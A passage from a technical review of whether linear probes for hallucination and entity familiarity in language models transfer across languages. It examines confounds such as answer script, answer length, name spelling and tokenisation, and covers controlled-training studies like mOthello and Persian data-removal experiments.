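| Llama, prompt point | 0.953 | 0.898 | 0.932 | 0.769 |
| Llama, last answer token | 0.963 | 0.924 | 0.949 | 0.811 |
| Mistral, prompt point | 0.939 | 0.917 | 0.893 | 0.755 |
| Mistral, last answer token | 0.991 | 0.939 | 0.977 | 0.894 |
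| Qwen2.5, prompt point | 0.943 | 0.876 | 0.962 | 0.771 |
| Qwen2.5, last answer token | 0.964 | 0.934 | 0.981 | 0.837 |

Transfer scores range from 0.876 to 0.991, and the Hindi-trained probe beats the English-trained one in all six rows of the paper's table. On average, Hindi-trained probes score 0.010 above probes trained on Hinglish itself, and English-trained probes score 0.034 below them. The paper's text gives 0.017 and 0.043, which do not match the table. Singh concludes that the signal persists well under code-mixing and suggests that Hindi-trained probes benefit from the grammar and script that Hinglish shares with Hindi.

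Overlap between the Hindi and Hinglish data offers another explanation. Singh made the Hinglish items from the Hindi ones, aiming to replace 40% of the nouns, verbs and other content words with English translations from a dictionary. The Hindi-trained probe was trained on all the Hindi items, including the original of every Hinglish item in the test, while the Hinglish-trained probe was cross-validated on items left out of its training. That difference alone could push a transfer ratio above 1. The English-trained probe had about half as many training items, which can match only about half of the Hinglish ones.

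Another problem is how few faithful answers some models gave. From English to Hindi, the share of faithful answers fell from 86% to 24% for Llama, from 82% to 3% for Qwen2.5, and from 61% to under 1% for Mistral. Mistral's Hindi-trained probe therefore had only 17 faithful answers among 2,242 to train on. Mistral's share was also under 1% in Hinglish, or at most 22 answers. With 20 faithful answers, the usual approximation gives a 95% interval of about ±0.07 around an AUROC of 0.94, so Mistral's apparent gain of 0.046 at the prompt point could easily be noise. Llama's results deserve much more weight because it gave more than 500 faithful answers in each condition.

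### Do the labels follow the language of the answer?

Mistral's near-total failure in Hindi could be partly a scoring problem. Singh counts an answer as faithful if its word overlap with the reference, measured by F1, is at least 0.5:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

where $P$ is the share of the answer's words that appear in the reference and $R$ the share of the reference's words that appear in the answer. If the reference is "दिल्ली" and the model writes "Delhi", the overlap is zero and the correct answer counts as a hallucination. The system prompt was in English and did not tell the models which language to answer in. Singh does not report how many answers to Hindi questions were in English.

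A probe that detected only the script of the answer could then score very well. Suppose a model answers 15% of Hindi questions in Hindi, gets 40% of those right, and answers everything else in English. Then 6% of its answers count as faithful, all of them in Hindi script, while fewer than 10% of the answers that count as hallucinated are in Hindi script. Ranking answers by script alone gives an AUROC of 0.95, even though the probe doesn't detect whether any answer agrees with the passage. The probe could also work before the answer starts if the model has already settled on a language by the end of the prompt.

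Consistent with this suspicion, the Hindi-trained probe for Mistral at the prompt point did best at layer 2, which is early for a model to have compared a question with a passage. But with only 17 faithful answers, layer 2 could have done best by chance.

Script cannot explain all of the results. Answers to English questions were presumably almost all in English, so an English-trained probe had little chance to learn script as a cue, and it still scored at least 0.876 on Hinglish. But these probes did better on Hinglish than on English in every row of the table, by 0.13 for Llama at the prompt point. It would be odd for a detector of faithfulness to do better outside its training language. Singh suggests that right and wrong answers may differ more inside a model when it is working in a language it handles poorly. Another possibility is that the Hinglish labels depend more on a feature that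 is easy to read in any language.

The probe may be detecting answer length, because the overlap score penalises long answers. If the reference has two words and a model puts both into a seven-word sentence, F1 is 0.44 and the answer counts as hallucinated. A probe trained in English could learn to tell short phrases from full sentences and use the same distinction in Hinglish.

*BHRAM-IL*, a benchmark of hallucinations in English and four Indian languages, shows how much the scoring method can affect results. The average score across fourteen models was 0.23 on the main measure and 0.385 on a fuzzy measure that corrects for language. Some of the increase may come from accepting near matches in the right language, so the difference doesn't measure how often models answered in the wrong language.

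Singh's stored answers would allow a better check. A judge could regrade them, accepting a correct answer in either language, and the probes could be retrained on the new labels. A baseline that uses only the script and length of each answer would show how much of the original AUROC those features explain. The probe's AUROC on Hindi-script answers alone would be the most informative result.

### French, Bangla and Amharic

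*MULTIHALUDET* (Alvi, Sayeedi and Sayeedi, 2026) keeps labels the same across languages by supplying the answers. It gives Mistral-7B and Llama-2-7B a question with a correct or incorrect answer, and a detector predicts whether the answer is correct. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash translated two English data sets into French, Bangla and Amharic, and every translated question-answer pair kept its English label. This design is closer to the studies of true and false statements than to predicting whether the model itself will answer correctly.

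The AUROC falls steadily from English to Amharic. Each cell gives the score for Mistral and then for Llama 2:

| Language | HaluEval | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|
| English | 0.984, 0.985 | 0.983, 0.982 |
| French | 0.962, 0.958 | 0.955, 0.949 |
| Bangla | 0.891, 0.884 | 0.876, 0.863 |
| Amharic | 0.785, 0.762 | 0.758, 0.734 |

Alvi and colleagues describe this as cross-lingual generalisation "without language-specific fine-tuning", and Singh cites it as transfer from English. The quoted phrase may mean only that the language models stayed unchanged. Alvi and colleagues describe five-fold cross-validation and a data set combining all four languages, but they do not state that the detector was trained only on English.

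If a separate detector was trained on each language, the table contains own-language scores, and the drop means the signal is weaker or harder to learn in Amharic. If one detector was trained on all four languages, it had already seen the test language and possibly translations of the test questions. The figures measure zero-shot transfer only if the detector was trained on English alone, and in that case the own-language scores needed to interpret them are missing.

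The detector also differs from a linear probe. It takes summary statistics from each layer, such as the length of the hidden state and the share of its values near zero, and combines them with the model's next-token probabilities using a small neural network and six other classifiers. Good results in French would therefore not show that French and English share a truth direction, because the detector's inputs don't include the direction of the hidden state.

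The source of the answers may be another cue. In the TriviaQA data, the correct answers are the references from the original data set, and the incorrect ones come from Google's Gemma-2-2B. A detector could do well by distinguishing the wording of the references from Gemma's, and some of that difference may remain after translation. Taking both correct and incorrect answers from Gemma would remove this cue.

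## Entity names and tokenisation as confounds

Names often stay the same when a question is translated. "Robert Lewandowski", for example, is spelled the same way in Polish, English and French. Suppose a classifier uses only the spelling of names to tell known ones from invented ones, with an AUROC of 0.75. If a study translates the questions but keeps the names, this classifier gets the same score in the second language. Its transfer ratio is 100%, although it has no information about what any language model knows.

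### Kept, transliterated or replaced

A translator can keep a name as it is, spell out its sound in another script, or use the form that speakers of the other language normally use. Each choice can push a transfer score up or down:

| Treatment | Example | What can raise the score | What can lower it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kept | "What is Warszawa?" | Cues from spelling and length carry over unchanged | The name looks out of place in the sentence |
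| Transliterated | Lewandowski as レヴァンドフスキ | Typical sounds and endings partly survive | The model may rarely have met the name in that script |
| Local form | "What is Warsaw?" | Only real names have a local form, which can give away the label | The model may not connect the two forms |

When questions are translated from Polish into English, the spelling of a name can indicate whether the place is real. A translator can turn "Warszawa" into "Warsaw" but has no English form for an invented Polish town, so some known cities look English while the invented ones still look Polish. A probe trained on the English questions could learn to separate English from Polish spelling, and would then be of little use on Polish questions, where every name looks Polish.

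Whether it is better to keep an entity's original name or use its local form depends on the study's question. Keeping the name tests whether a probe still works when the surrounding words change. Using the local form also tests whether the model links two names for the same thing. Brzezinka kept even the Polish spelling of Fryderyk Chopin, whose first name is usually written Frédéric in English. Xiao and colleagues and Li and colleagues used machine-translated data, which may keep some names and change others.

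### Separating the name from the stem

A two-by-two design can separate the effect of the name from that of the question stem:

| | Polish name | English name |
|---|---|---|
| Polish stem | "Czym jest Warszawa?" | "Czym jest Warsaw?" |
| English stem | "What is Warszawa?" | "What is Warsaw?" |

A probe learns from the top-left combination and is then tested on new cities in all four. Suppose it gets these invented AUROCs:

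| | Polish names | English names |
|---|---|---|
| Polish stem | 0.95 | 0.80 |
| English stem | 0.93 | 0.88 |

A study that translated everything at once would see only the drop from 0.95 to 0.88. The grid shows that the English stem costs just 0.02 when the name stays Polish, while the English name costs 0.15 when the stem stays Polish. If the two losses simply added up, the fully English question would score 0.78. The difference between the actual score and that sum is the interaction:

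$$I = A_{EE} - A_{EP} - A_{PE} + A_{PP} = 0.88 - 0.93 - 0.80 + 0.95 = 0.10$$

The first letter gives the language of the stem and the second gives the language of the name. A positive interaction means that the probe does better when the stem and name are in the same language. Part of the loss on "Czym jest Warsaw?" would then come from mixing languages rather than from the English name itself. Each combination also needs its own probe as the denominator, because a mixed question may be harder for any probe.

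Brzezinka's language switch fills only the left column of this grid. *Are Knowledge and Reference in Multilingual Language Models Cross-Lingually Consistent?* (2025) compares cells along a row instead, although it studies a model's predictions rather than a probe. It switches only the subject of a sentence into another language and checks whether the model still ranks the possible answers in the same order. The score doesn't measure whether the answers are true, so a model can get a perfect consistency score even if its answers are wrong in both versions.

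The full grid is hard to fill with Polish and English, because few Polish towns have a separate English name. Polish has its own names for many foreign cities, such as Londyn, Paryż and Rzym for London, Paris and Rome, but the obscure places needed for comparison rarely have two names. A language with a different script avoids this problem, because every name has to change and the same rules can convert real and invented names.

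Grammar can also change a name. Questions with "Kim jest" ("Who is") leave the name of the ski jumper Adam Małysz in its basic form, but "about Adam Małysz" is "o Adamie Małyszu" in Polish, so the name is a different string from the one in the English question. The neutral stem that Brzezinka used as a check on wording, "Co wiesz o ...?" ("What do you know about ...?"), requires the changed form. Brzezinka does not mention inflecting the names, so either they stayed in their basic form and the questions were ungrammatical, or the check changed the names along with the stem.

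### Names in the gap between languages

Studies of question answering suggest that names account for part of the difference between languages. An early pattern came from Qi, Fernández and Bisazza (2023), in *Cross-Lingual Consistency of Factual Knowledge in Multilingual Language Models*. They gave models incomplete statements such as "Steve Jobs worked for" in 17 languages, with about ten candidate answers each, and compared the order in which a model ranked the candidates in two languages. For a statement with $N$ candidates, the agreement is

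$$\sum_{j=1}^{N} w_j\, P_j, \qquad w_j = \frac{e^{N-j}}{\sum_{k=1}^{N} e^{N-k}}$$

where $P_j$ is the share of the top $j$ candidates that the two rankings have in common. With ten candidates, the first place alone makes up 63% of the score. The average over all statements is called RankC.

RankC averaged only 25% across language pairs for BLOOM-3b, the least consistent of the three main models. Random rankings of ten candidates would score about 16%. English, French, Spanish and Catalan agreed with one another far more than average, and so did Russian and Ukrainian. Vietnamese and Turkish also agreed well with the western European languages, which belong to other families but share their Latin alphabet. Across the 17 languages, consistency correlated moderately with family relationship but not significantly with grammatical similarity. Related languages have many words in common, so this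 correlation may partly reflect shared subwords, the word fragments that a tokeniser reuses in both languages.

Facts that appear in many languages complicate this comparison, because a model may have learned them separately in each. *ECLeKTic* (Goldman, Shaham and colleagues, 2025) tries to avoid this by using facts from Wikipedia articles that existed in only one of 12 languages. The team generated 384 questions from these articles, translated each into the other 11 languages and had people check the results. The transfer score is the share of the questions a model answers correctly in the source language that it also answers correctly in another language.

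Among eight models of that time, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Pro had the best transfer scores, at 67.0% and 65.0%. The open models ranged from 17.2% for OLMo 2 7B to 40.3% for Gemma 2 9B. For Gemini 2.0 Pro, transfer was much higher between languages with the same script. Transfer between Indonesian and the European languages was about as high as transfer among the European languages, even though Indonesian is unrelated to them. Scores for single language pairs ranged from 23.5% (Portuguese to Japanese) to 100% (German to Indonesian), but these extremes are based on few questions, since only 16 came from German and 28 from Portuguese.

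Goldman and colleagues attribute this to shared script, but it could largely be due to shared names. A German actor's name is spelled the same in an Indonesian question but has to be transliterated in a Japanese or Hindi one. Since the actor has no article in those languages, the model may never have seen the transliterated name. The paper's data cannot separate the two explanations, because the name and the rest of the question change script together.

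They also gave Gemini 2.0 Flash increasingly informative hints:

| Information added to the question | Transfer score |
|---|---|
| None | 62.3% |
| A general hint to use knowledge from another language | 64.4% |
| The name of the source language | 70.0% |
| The title of the article in the source language | 75.8% |
| The relevant passage | 96.0% |

The model almost always succeeded when given the passage, so it had little trouble understanding the translated questions. Giving it the article's title, which is often the original form of a name, closed 40% of the gap in performance between no hint and the passage. But the name of the language alone produced more than half of that gain, and a title usually reveals its language too. A title can also be the answer. In one example, the question asks who usually dubs Brad Pitt in German films, and the German article is about that actor, Tobias Meister.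 The hints are therefore only weak evidence about names.

### Giving the model the English name

A cleaner test changes only the name. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) ran such a test in *On the Entity-Level Alignment in Crosslingual Consistency*, using 2,619 facts, 17 languages and 12 models. Each fact links a subject to an object, such as France to its capital, Paris. They first had every model translate the subjects and objects between all 136 pairs of languages. In every model, language pairs with better translations also had more consistent answers, with correlations above 0.7 for subjects and above 0.5 for objects.

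Correlations like these would also appear if a model handled some languages better than others. Liu and colleagues report that, in the Gemma and Qwen models, more than 99% of consistently answered facts had at least one name that the model could translate in at least one direction. This is weak evidence, because by the same lenient standard Gemma 3 12B could translate a name in nearly 100% of all facts, consistent or not. The facts with no translatable name are more informative. Models gave consistent correct answers for fewer than 10% of them, while Llama 3.1 8B did so for 60% of facts overall. Obscurity could still explain both the failure to translate and the failure to answer consistently and correctly, because a model is likely to have little information about an entity whose name it cannot translate.

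The experiment on the name itself gives stronger evidence. Liu and colleagues either replaced the subject of a question with its English name or added the English name in brackets after the original. A Japanese question about the capital of フランス would then contain "France" or "フランス (France)". The rest of the question stayed in Japanese, and the model still had to answer in Japanese. These are average accuracies for the largest model in each family:

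| Model | Original name | English name instead | Both names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.76 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.76 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.65 | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| OLMo 2 13B | 0.43 | 0.54 | 0.56 |

With both names, the models made about a tenth to a quarter fewer errors. Names probably account for a larger share of the gap between languages than that, since some of the errors concern facts that a model does not know in English either, but they clearly do not account for all of it in these models. The gains were largest for OLMo, whose training data are mostly English, and for languages with a non-Latin script. In the smallest OLMo model, replacing the name made answers slightly less consistent, while adding the English name made them slightly more consistent.

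Changing the name in the question also changed the hidden states. Liu and colleagues passed intermediate hidden states of Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 2 13B through the models' output layer to see how highly the correct answer ranked at each layer. The correct answer ranked higher when the question used an English name, both in the language of the question and in the other languages they tracked, especially in later layers. A probe on those layers could therefore give a different score to the same question about the same country when only the name changes.

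A model can answer questions about local knowledge better in the local language than in English. In *LLMs Are Globally Multilingual Yet Locally Monolingual*, Kang and Kim (2025) tested models on exam questions about Chinese, Korean and Arabic local knowledge, and on machine translations of them into English. Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite answered 78% of the Korean questions correctly in Korean and 68% in English. Its accuracy fell by a similar amount on the Chinese questions. Llama 3.1 70B did better on the Arabic questions in English (75%) than in Arabic (71%). Kang and Kim translated whole questions, so their results don't show how much of the loss in English came from names.

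The two results are compatible if a model retrieves facts most easily through the form of the name that was most common in its training data. That form is probably English for France and Korean for a minor Korean official. A probe could show the same pattern, in which case tests with English names would favour internationally famous entities, and tests with original names would favour entities known mainly in their home country.

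### What a tokeniser does to a name

Names also differ in how a tokeniser splits them. Many tokenisers start from bytes, the units in which computers store text, and merge frequent sequences into longer pieces. "Lewandowski" has 11 letters of one byte each. The Japanese form, レヴァンドフスキ, has 8 characters of three bytes each, 24 bytes in total. If a tokeniser has merged few of the sequences in the Japanese form, it can split the name into more pieces in Japanese than in Polish, even though the Japanese form has fewer characters.

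Tokenisers differ widely even within one language. Brzezinka's earlier study of Bielik counted the tokens in the athletes' names under the two tokenisers that the models use:

| | Bielik 1.5B and 4.5B | Bielik 7B and 11B |
|---|---|---|
| Range | 2–8 tokens | 4–11 tokens |
| Average, known athletes | 3.19 | 6.17 |
| Average, obscure athletes | 3.98 | 6.02 |
| Average, invented athletes | 3.90 | 6.76 |
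| AUROC of token count, known against invented | 0.68 | 0.61 |
| AUROC of token count, known against obscure | 0.69 | 0.52 |

Tokenisers tend to split frequent names into fewer tokens, so token count alone can partly separate known from unknown people. With the smaller models' tokeniser, it does so even when all the names are real, so the test with obscure names doesn't fully rule out token count as a cue. With the other tokeniser, token count hardly separates known from obscure athletes, although the people, spelling and language are the same.

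A change of language can have the same effect as this change of tokeniser. Token count may be a useful cue in Polish but not in Thai, if famous and invented names are both split into many tokens in Thai spelling. A probe that relied on the cue would then lose accuracy in Thai even if the model knew the people equally well. If a study leaves the names unchanged, the cue carries over in full and raises the transfer ratio. Reading the hidden state at the prompt point doesn't necessarily remove the cue, because each extra token in the name moves the last token one position later.

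The token at the prompt point can differ between languages. A question in English ends with "?", one in Chinese usually with "？" and one in Arabic with "؟", and these are normally different tokens. *Large Language Models Are Cross-Lingual Knowledge-Free Reasoners* reads hidden states at the last token of the question because the number of tokens varies between languages, and adds the appropriate question mark where one is missing to keep that token consistent across data sets. If every question in a language ends in the same token, the difference between languages may be mostly an offset, which leaves AUROC unchanged. If some questions end in a content word instead, the hidden state also reflects that word.

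Word order matters too. In "Who is Robert Lewandowski?", only the question mark follows the name, but in Japanese the name would normally come first, with the rest of the question after it. This gives the model several more tokens in which to process the name before the probe reads the hidden state. Ending every prompt with the same instruction or a fixed marker reduces this difference. Ahmad and colleagues converted every prompt into tokens and back before recording activations, which can reveal damaged text but does not make the prompts equally long.

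Shared subwords can also help a probe transfer from one language to another. The surnames "Lewandowski" and "Lewandowicz" may share most of their tokens with each other and with many other Polish names. A probe that has learned which combinations of fragments look unusual in Polish can use the same fragments in English or German, but not in Japanese. If a probe transfers well between languages written in the Latin alphabet but poorly to others, either shared knowledge or shared fragments could therefore explain the result. Researchers who train models on artificial languages can choose in advance which tokens the languages share.

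### How well Brzezinka's names were matched

In the newer of two data sets, Brzezinka selected invented names so that their token counts would resemble those of real ones. The Polish–English switch, however, used the older set, which was matched less closely:

| | Older set | Newer, graded set |
|---|---|---|
| Use | Polish–English switch | Popularity of Polish entities |

| AUROC of token count | 0.49 to 0.68 | 0.50 to 0.57 |
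| Tokenisers checked | Bielik's two | Those of all four model families |
| AUROC of best character-based classifier | Not reported | 0.786 |

The range of 0.50 to 0.57 is for the Bielik tokenisers that guided the selection. Across all four families, token count reached at most 0.56 for any type of entity. In the older set, the match was good for writers and musicians, at about 0.50, but weaker for athletes and, with one tokeniser, for cities. That tokeniser encodes several large Polish cities as single tokens, which no invented town could match. Brzezinka gives no token-count score on the older set for the tokeniser of Gemma-4, the family whose transfer fell to between 74% and 93% on new names.

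For the graded set, Brzezinka also trained classifiers on the names' characters alone, without a language model. The best used short sequences of letters and reached an AUROC of 0.786. Probes on the largest model in each family scored higher, at 0.934 for Bielik, 0.903 for PLLuM, 0.871 for Gemma-4 and 0.859 for Qwen3. Measured above the 0.5 expected from guessing, the best character classifier's score is 66% of the Bielik probe's and 80% of the Qwen3 probe's.

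The figure of 0.786 is better seen as a minimum for how far the naturalness of a name can separate the groups, though Brzezinka calls it a ceiling. The character classifier was trained on a small set of names, whereas a language model's training data contains vast numbers of Polish names, so the model may be much better at distinguishing natural-sounding ones. A probe could use that information even if the particular person never appeared in the training data.

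The older data suggest how strong a cue from names might be. In the Bielik models, probes separated obscure athletes from invented ones with an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.91, although the models presumably knew almost nothing about either group. Brzezinka suggests this reflects how plausible the names look or some slight familiarity with the real ones. Neither explanation undermines the main finding for Bielik, because its probes separated known from obscure athletes almost perfectly, and token count cannot produce an AUROC near 1.

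Spelling is a more serious alternative explanation for Gemma-4 and Qwen3. Their probes separate real from invented names fairly well but hardly follow page views among the real ones, as a detector of plausible names would. However, on the older set, Gemma-4's probes separated known real names from obscure real names with an average AUROC of 0.94, which is evidence against this explanation for that model.

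Gemma-4's 74% to 93% could also come from a probe that transferred only a spelling cue. If the cue alone had an AUROC of 0.786, as in the graded set, the transfer ratio would be 92% or 86%, given Gemma-4's own-language averages of 0.85 and 0.91 in the earlier study. This comparison is rough, because the figures come from different names and Brzezinka does not give the ratio for each type of test. But because the names stayed the same, a character classifier could be run on the older set, without any language model, to show how much transfer to expect from spelling alone.

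### Controls for a convincing test

The following controls address different ways in which names can distort a transfer score:

| Control | What it rules out |
|---|---|
| All four combinations of stem and name, tested on new names | An effect of the name that looks like an effect of the question's language, or the reverse |
| Real but unfamiliar names as the comparison group | A probe that detects names that look made up |
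| The same conversion rules for real and invented names | A label that shows in the form of the name |
| Token counts matched in each language and for each model | A probe that detects how many pieces a name has |
| Character and token classifiers trained in one language and tested in the other | Transfer through spelling or shared subwords |
| A check that the model can match each name to its translation | Failure to recognise the name in the second language |
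| The same final token in every prompt | Differences that come from punctuation at the prompt point |

People who became famous after a model was trained are a good comparison group, and Brzezinka suggests using such entities. Their names are real and should not differ consistently in spelling or token count from the names of people who became famous earlier. If a probe still gives them low scores, it is much more likely to be measuring familiarity.

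The text-only classifiers, like the probe, should be trained in one language and tested in the other, because testing them in a single language would not measure how much of the cue remains after translation. A study should also test whether the probe adds anything to these classifiers, for example by comparing only known and unknown names that the character classifier rates as equally plausible.

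Liu and colleagues' translation task could help to interpret low transfer by checking whether a model can match a name to its translation. If a probe fails mainly on names that the model cannot translate, the model probably does not recognise those names, and the familiarity direction may still be the same in both languages. If the probe fails just as often on names that the model translates correctly, a difference in direction or layer becomes more likely.

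The full grid also needs more names than the older data set has. With 42 known and 42 unknown names, the 95% interval around an AUROC of 0.90 is about ±0.07. The interaction combines four such scores, so its interval would be about ±0.14 if their errors were independent. That is too wide to detect the 0.10 in the example above. Using the same entities in all four combinations should narrow it somewhat. With 300 real and 60 invented names, as in the graded set, the interaction's interval would be about ±0.07 even if the errors were independent.

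## Models trained on controlled multilingual data

Nobody knows in which language an ordinary language model learned a fact. Suppose a probe trained on Polish questions about Robert Lewandowski also works on English ones. The model may have learned about him from Polish text and be using that knowledge in English. But its training data probably included English text about him too, so it may have learned the same facts separately in each language. Either case can produce the same answers and probe scores. Researchers who train a model themselves can remove this doubt, because they decide what text the model is trained on in each language and, if the languages are artificial, which tokens the languages share.

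### A board game in several languages

Hua, Yun and Pavlick (2024), in *mOthello*, trained small models on transcripts of Othello, a game in which two players place black and white pieces on a 64-square board and flip each other's pieces. A transcript lists only the squares played, but the legal next moves depend on where each player's pieces are. The transcripts use artificial languages, each with its own tokens for the 64 squares. Each of the 20 million training games was written in one randomly chosen language, so the models had no translations to learn from.

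The probe, a nonlinear network with one hidden layer, reads a hidden state and predicts whether each board square is empty, black or white. In a model whose two languages had no tokens in common, a probe at the 6th of 8 layers got 96.5% of squares right in the language it was trained on and 52.7% in the other. The transfer ratio is 55%, but this probably reflects no transfer, because a probe tested in its training language already gets 53.9% at layer 0, presumably before the model has combined any moves. Cross-language accuracy was at most 57.8% at any layer, so the choice of layer does not explain the failure.

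Hua and colleagues then gave some squares the same token in both languages. In these experiments, the first language always writes a move as a single token, and the second writes it in one of three ways:

| How the second language writes a move | No shared tokens | 1 shared | 2 shared | 4 shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One token | 0.53 | 0.82 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| One to three tokens | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.73 | 0.97 |
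| One token for the row, one for the column | 0.51 | 0.59 | 0.67 | 0.97 |

A probe transferred almost perfectly between languages that shared four tokens, even when they wrote moves differently. Accuracy was also 0.97 between two languages that had no tokens in common but each shared four with a third language.

Most training games would contain all four tokens, because a full game uses nearly every square. Names and numerals shared between natural languages are much less evenly spread.

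Some probes predicted the board almost perfectly but with black and white swapped. Hua and colleagues count these as successes because the swapped board contains the same information, although the probes would be failures under an ordinary transfer score.

In a model trained on 20 languages without shared tokens, the languages formed clusters, and probes transferred well within a cluster but poorly between clusters. Each move was written as one arbitrary token in every language, so no two languages were more closely related than any other two, and the clusters must have arisen by chance during training. A low score between two natural languages could also be partly an accident of one training run, which is a reason to compare several models before attributing it to linguistic distance.

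### A shared board without a shared skill

To test whether learning in one language helps in another, Hua and colleagues first trained models only on games that began with the same three moves, so the models still had other openings to learn. They then continued training the models on games with all kinds of openings, but in only one of the two languages.

With eight shared tokens, the board probe transferred well between the languages. Yet the extra training did not help the models predict legal moves in the second language, and their performance there declined. When Hua and colleagues used a probe to change the board recorded in the hidden states of models with aligned languages, the predicted moves changed to match, so these models were using the information the probe found. A probe from the other language worked almost as well for this as one from the same language, averaging 0.20 errors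 against 0.19.

The likely explanation is that a model's last step in making a prediction is to turn the board into tokens of a particular language, and training in one language may improve this step only for that language. Hua and colleagues tested a remedy by training models that read either language but always wrote the next move in a third set of tokens. Extra training in one language then helped in the other too. It helped equally in both when each language wrote every move as one token, and somewhat less in the other language otherwise.

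A model trained further in only one language may simply get worse at producing the other language's tokens, even if its grasp of the game improves in both. A common set of output tokens also prevents this forgetting, so the experiment does not show how much of the original failure was due to it.

In either case, successful probe transfer means that the model represents something compatibly in two languages. A fact it later learns in one language may still be unavailable in the other. For example, a probe might detect mentions of Lewandowski in both Polish and English, while the model can use a newly learned fact about him only in Polish.

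### Failed transfer without a difference in knowledge

Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026), in *MetaOthello*, found the opposite mismatch, in which probes look unrelated although the information behind them has the same structure. They trained a model on ordinary Othello and on a version that used the same 64 tokens but scrambled which square each one stood for. The two versions are like two languages that have the same words with different meanings.

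Linear probes for the two versions had a cosine similarity of about 0.03, no higher than that of random directions, so a probe for one version would presumably fail on the other. A single rotation at each layer raised the similarity to 0.98. A rotation can raise the similarity of even random probes to 0.68, so 0.68 is the right baseline for that result.

Chawla and colleagues also ran a test that did not depend on the probes. They found the single rotation that best matched the hidden states of the two versions across all layers, and applied it to new games. Given the rotated states at any layer but the last, the model predicted moves in the scrambled version almost perfectly. This is better evidence of a common geometry than Xiao and colleagues' linear projection.

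Two sets of representations can have the same structure, up to a rotation, without sharing any storage. *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* (2026) trained an English model and a German model separately. When a hidden state from the English model was rotated and inserted into the German one, it moved the German model's answer towards the intended capital city in 85% of cases, compared with 98% for the German model's own hidden states and about 50% for random ones. A single model could therefore, in principle, also learn the same facts twice, once in each language, and store them in matching forms.

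### Invented people in invented languages

Blum, Filippova and colleagues (2025, *Beyond the Rosetta Stone*) invented people, each with a city and year of birth and of death, to control which facts a model learns in which language. They also made two languages from sentence templates of random tokens. In one of them, "Luke Dunn hat Aust meet V from Wh Edmonton" means that Luke Dunn was born in Edmonton. By default, the languages share no template tokens, but names, cities and years are the same in both.

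Blum and colleagues trained models, most with about 2 million parameters, on data in two languages. Some facts appeared in both languages and others in only one. They tested the one-language facts with new templates in the same language and with templates in the other language. Accuracy was over 99% in the same language but ranged from 40% to 100% in the other, depending on the training data. One model had perfect accuracy on both years and cities in the language of training, but only on years in the other language.

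They also compared hidden states just before the answer. Let $X$ be the hidden states for several wordings of a fact in one language, and $Y$ those for the same fact in the other. Their unification score is

$$U = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\text{sim}(X,Y)}{\text{sim}(X,X)}\right]$$

where sim is the average cosine similarity and $\mathbb{E}$ the average over facts. A score of 1 means that changing the language alters the hidden state no more than changing the wording does. Across training runs, the score had a correlation of 0.97 with cross-language accuracy.

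Part of that correlation comes from the share of facts taught in both languages, which is also strongly related to accuracy. But two further experiments point to specific causes. In the first, Blum and colleagues either added facts to make each city and year equally common in both languages, or added the same number of facts to increase the imbalance. Cross-language accuracy was worst with the imbalanced data. If one language mentions Berlin more often, the language is a clue to the answer, so keeping the two languages separate helps the model predict it.

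The second experiment varied how easy the languages were to tell apart. The models read text one character at a time, and the templates were either in lower case in both languages or in upper case in one of them. Facts transferred better when the templates were in lower case in both languages. Names kept their normal spelling throughout, so the script of the surrounding words can affect transfer even when the name does not change. Goldman and colleagues could not show this with their data.

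Blum and colleagues did not train a probe, and one could give a different result from their unification score. A constant offset between the languages lowers cosine similarity but leaves a probe's AUROC unchanged, so a probe might transfer even where the score is low. They also computed the score on facts that appeared in both languages in the model's training data, so the evidence about facts taught in only one language comes from the model's answers. A direct test would train a probe for city of birth in one language, then apply it in the other language to people who appeared in the model's training data only in the first.

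Facts are also easier to recall in another language when the entities' names stay the same. *Rote Learning Considered Useful* (2025) had Qwen2.5-1.5B memorise facts linked by a meaningless token, then used English prompts about some of them to teach the model what the token meant. The model could not recall the remaining facts from prompts in other languages if the entities' names were different.

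### Removing people from Persian text

*Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions* applies the same idea to real languages by removing facts from the training data instead of inventing them. The researchers took a 572-million-parameter model trained on English and continued training versions of it on about 60 billion tokens of Persian, with some English mixed in to limit forgetting. They filtered the Persian text to remove material about the subjects of 500 facts, such as where Albert Einstein died. They tested only the model's outputs, not its hidden states.

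The researchers insert the correct answer and four wrong ones into sentences and count the one to which the model gives the highest average probability per token as its choice, so the model never has to write an answer. In the random test, the wrong answers come from other facts of the same kind. In the hard test, they are closely related to the correct one. For a question about a country's capital, they include the country's largest other city and the capitals of its neighbours.

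| Persian training text | Persian accuracy, random | Persian accuracy, hard | Hard, facts answered correctly in English |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.4% | 26.0% | 27.5% |
| Everything | 61.6% | 46.6% | 59.7% |
| Without sentences that contain both subject and answer | 54.2% | 40.0% | 48.9% |
| Without any sentence that contains the subject | 42.4% | 32.4% | 39.9% |
| Neutral sentences in place of those with the subject | 35.2% | 28.0% | 35.6% |
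| Random sentences removed | 61.4% | 47.2% | 61.6% |

Removing only the sentences that state a fact isn't enough, because the model can still learn the fact from a passage that mentions Einstein in one sentence and Princeton in the next. Removing random sentences of a similar total length did no harm, so the loss comes from the missing information rather than the smaller corpus.

The best estimate of transfer comes from the model that had read no Persian sentence about the subjects, whose 39.9% compares with 27.5% for the English model without any Persian training. If the 27.5% is a fair measure of guessing, about 17% of the facts it answered correctly in English carried over:

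$$\frac{0.399-0.275}{1-0.275}\approx 0.17$$

Some of the correct English answers must also have been guesses, since a model trained only on Persian got 32.8% right in English. If that is the guessing rate, the 572-million-parameter model knew only about 54% of the facts it got right in English, and the share of known facts that carried over would be closer to a third. These estimates are rough.

Transfer rose with the number of times the subject appeared in the English data. Persian scores were close to guessing for subjects with fewer than 1,000 mentions and reached 46% to 51% for those with 100,000 to 10 million. Even for subjects with 1 to 10 million mentions, a model trained on the full Persian text did much better, at 82%. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) also found that models in ordinary training recalled frequent facts better within each language.

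The researchers did not change how often a subject appeared in English, so this part of the study is observational. Accuracy in Persian also rose with how common the subject was in the removed Persian text. Since the model never saw that text, the subject's general fame must explain this trend, and it may explain part of the trend with English frequency.

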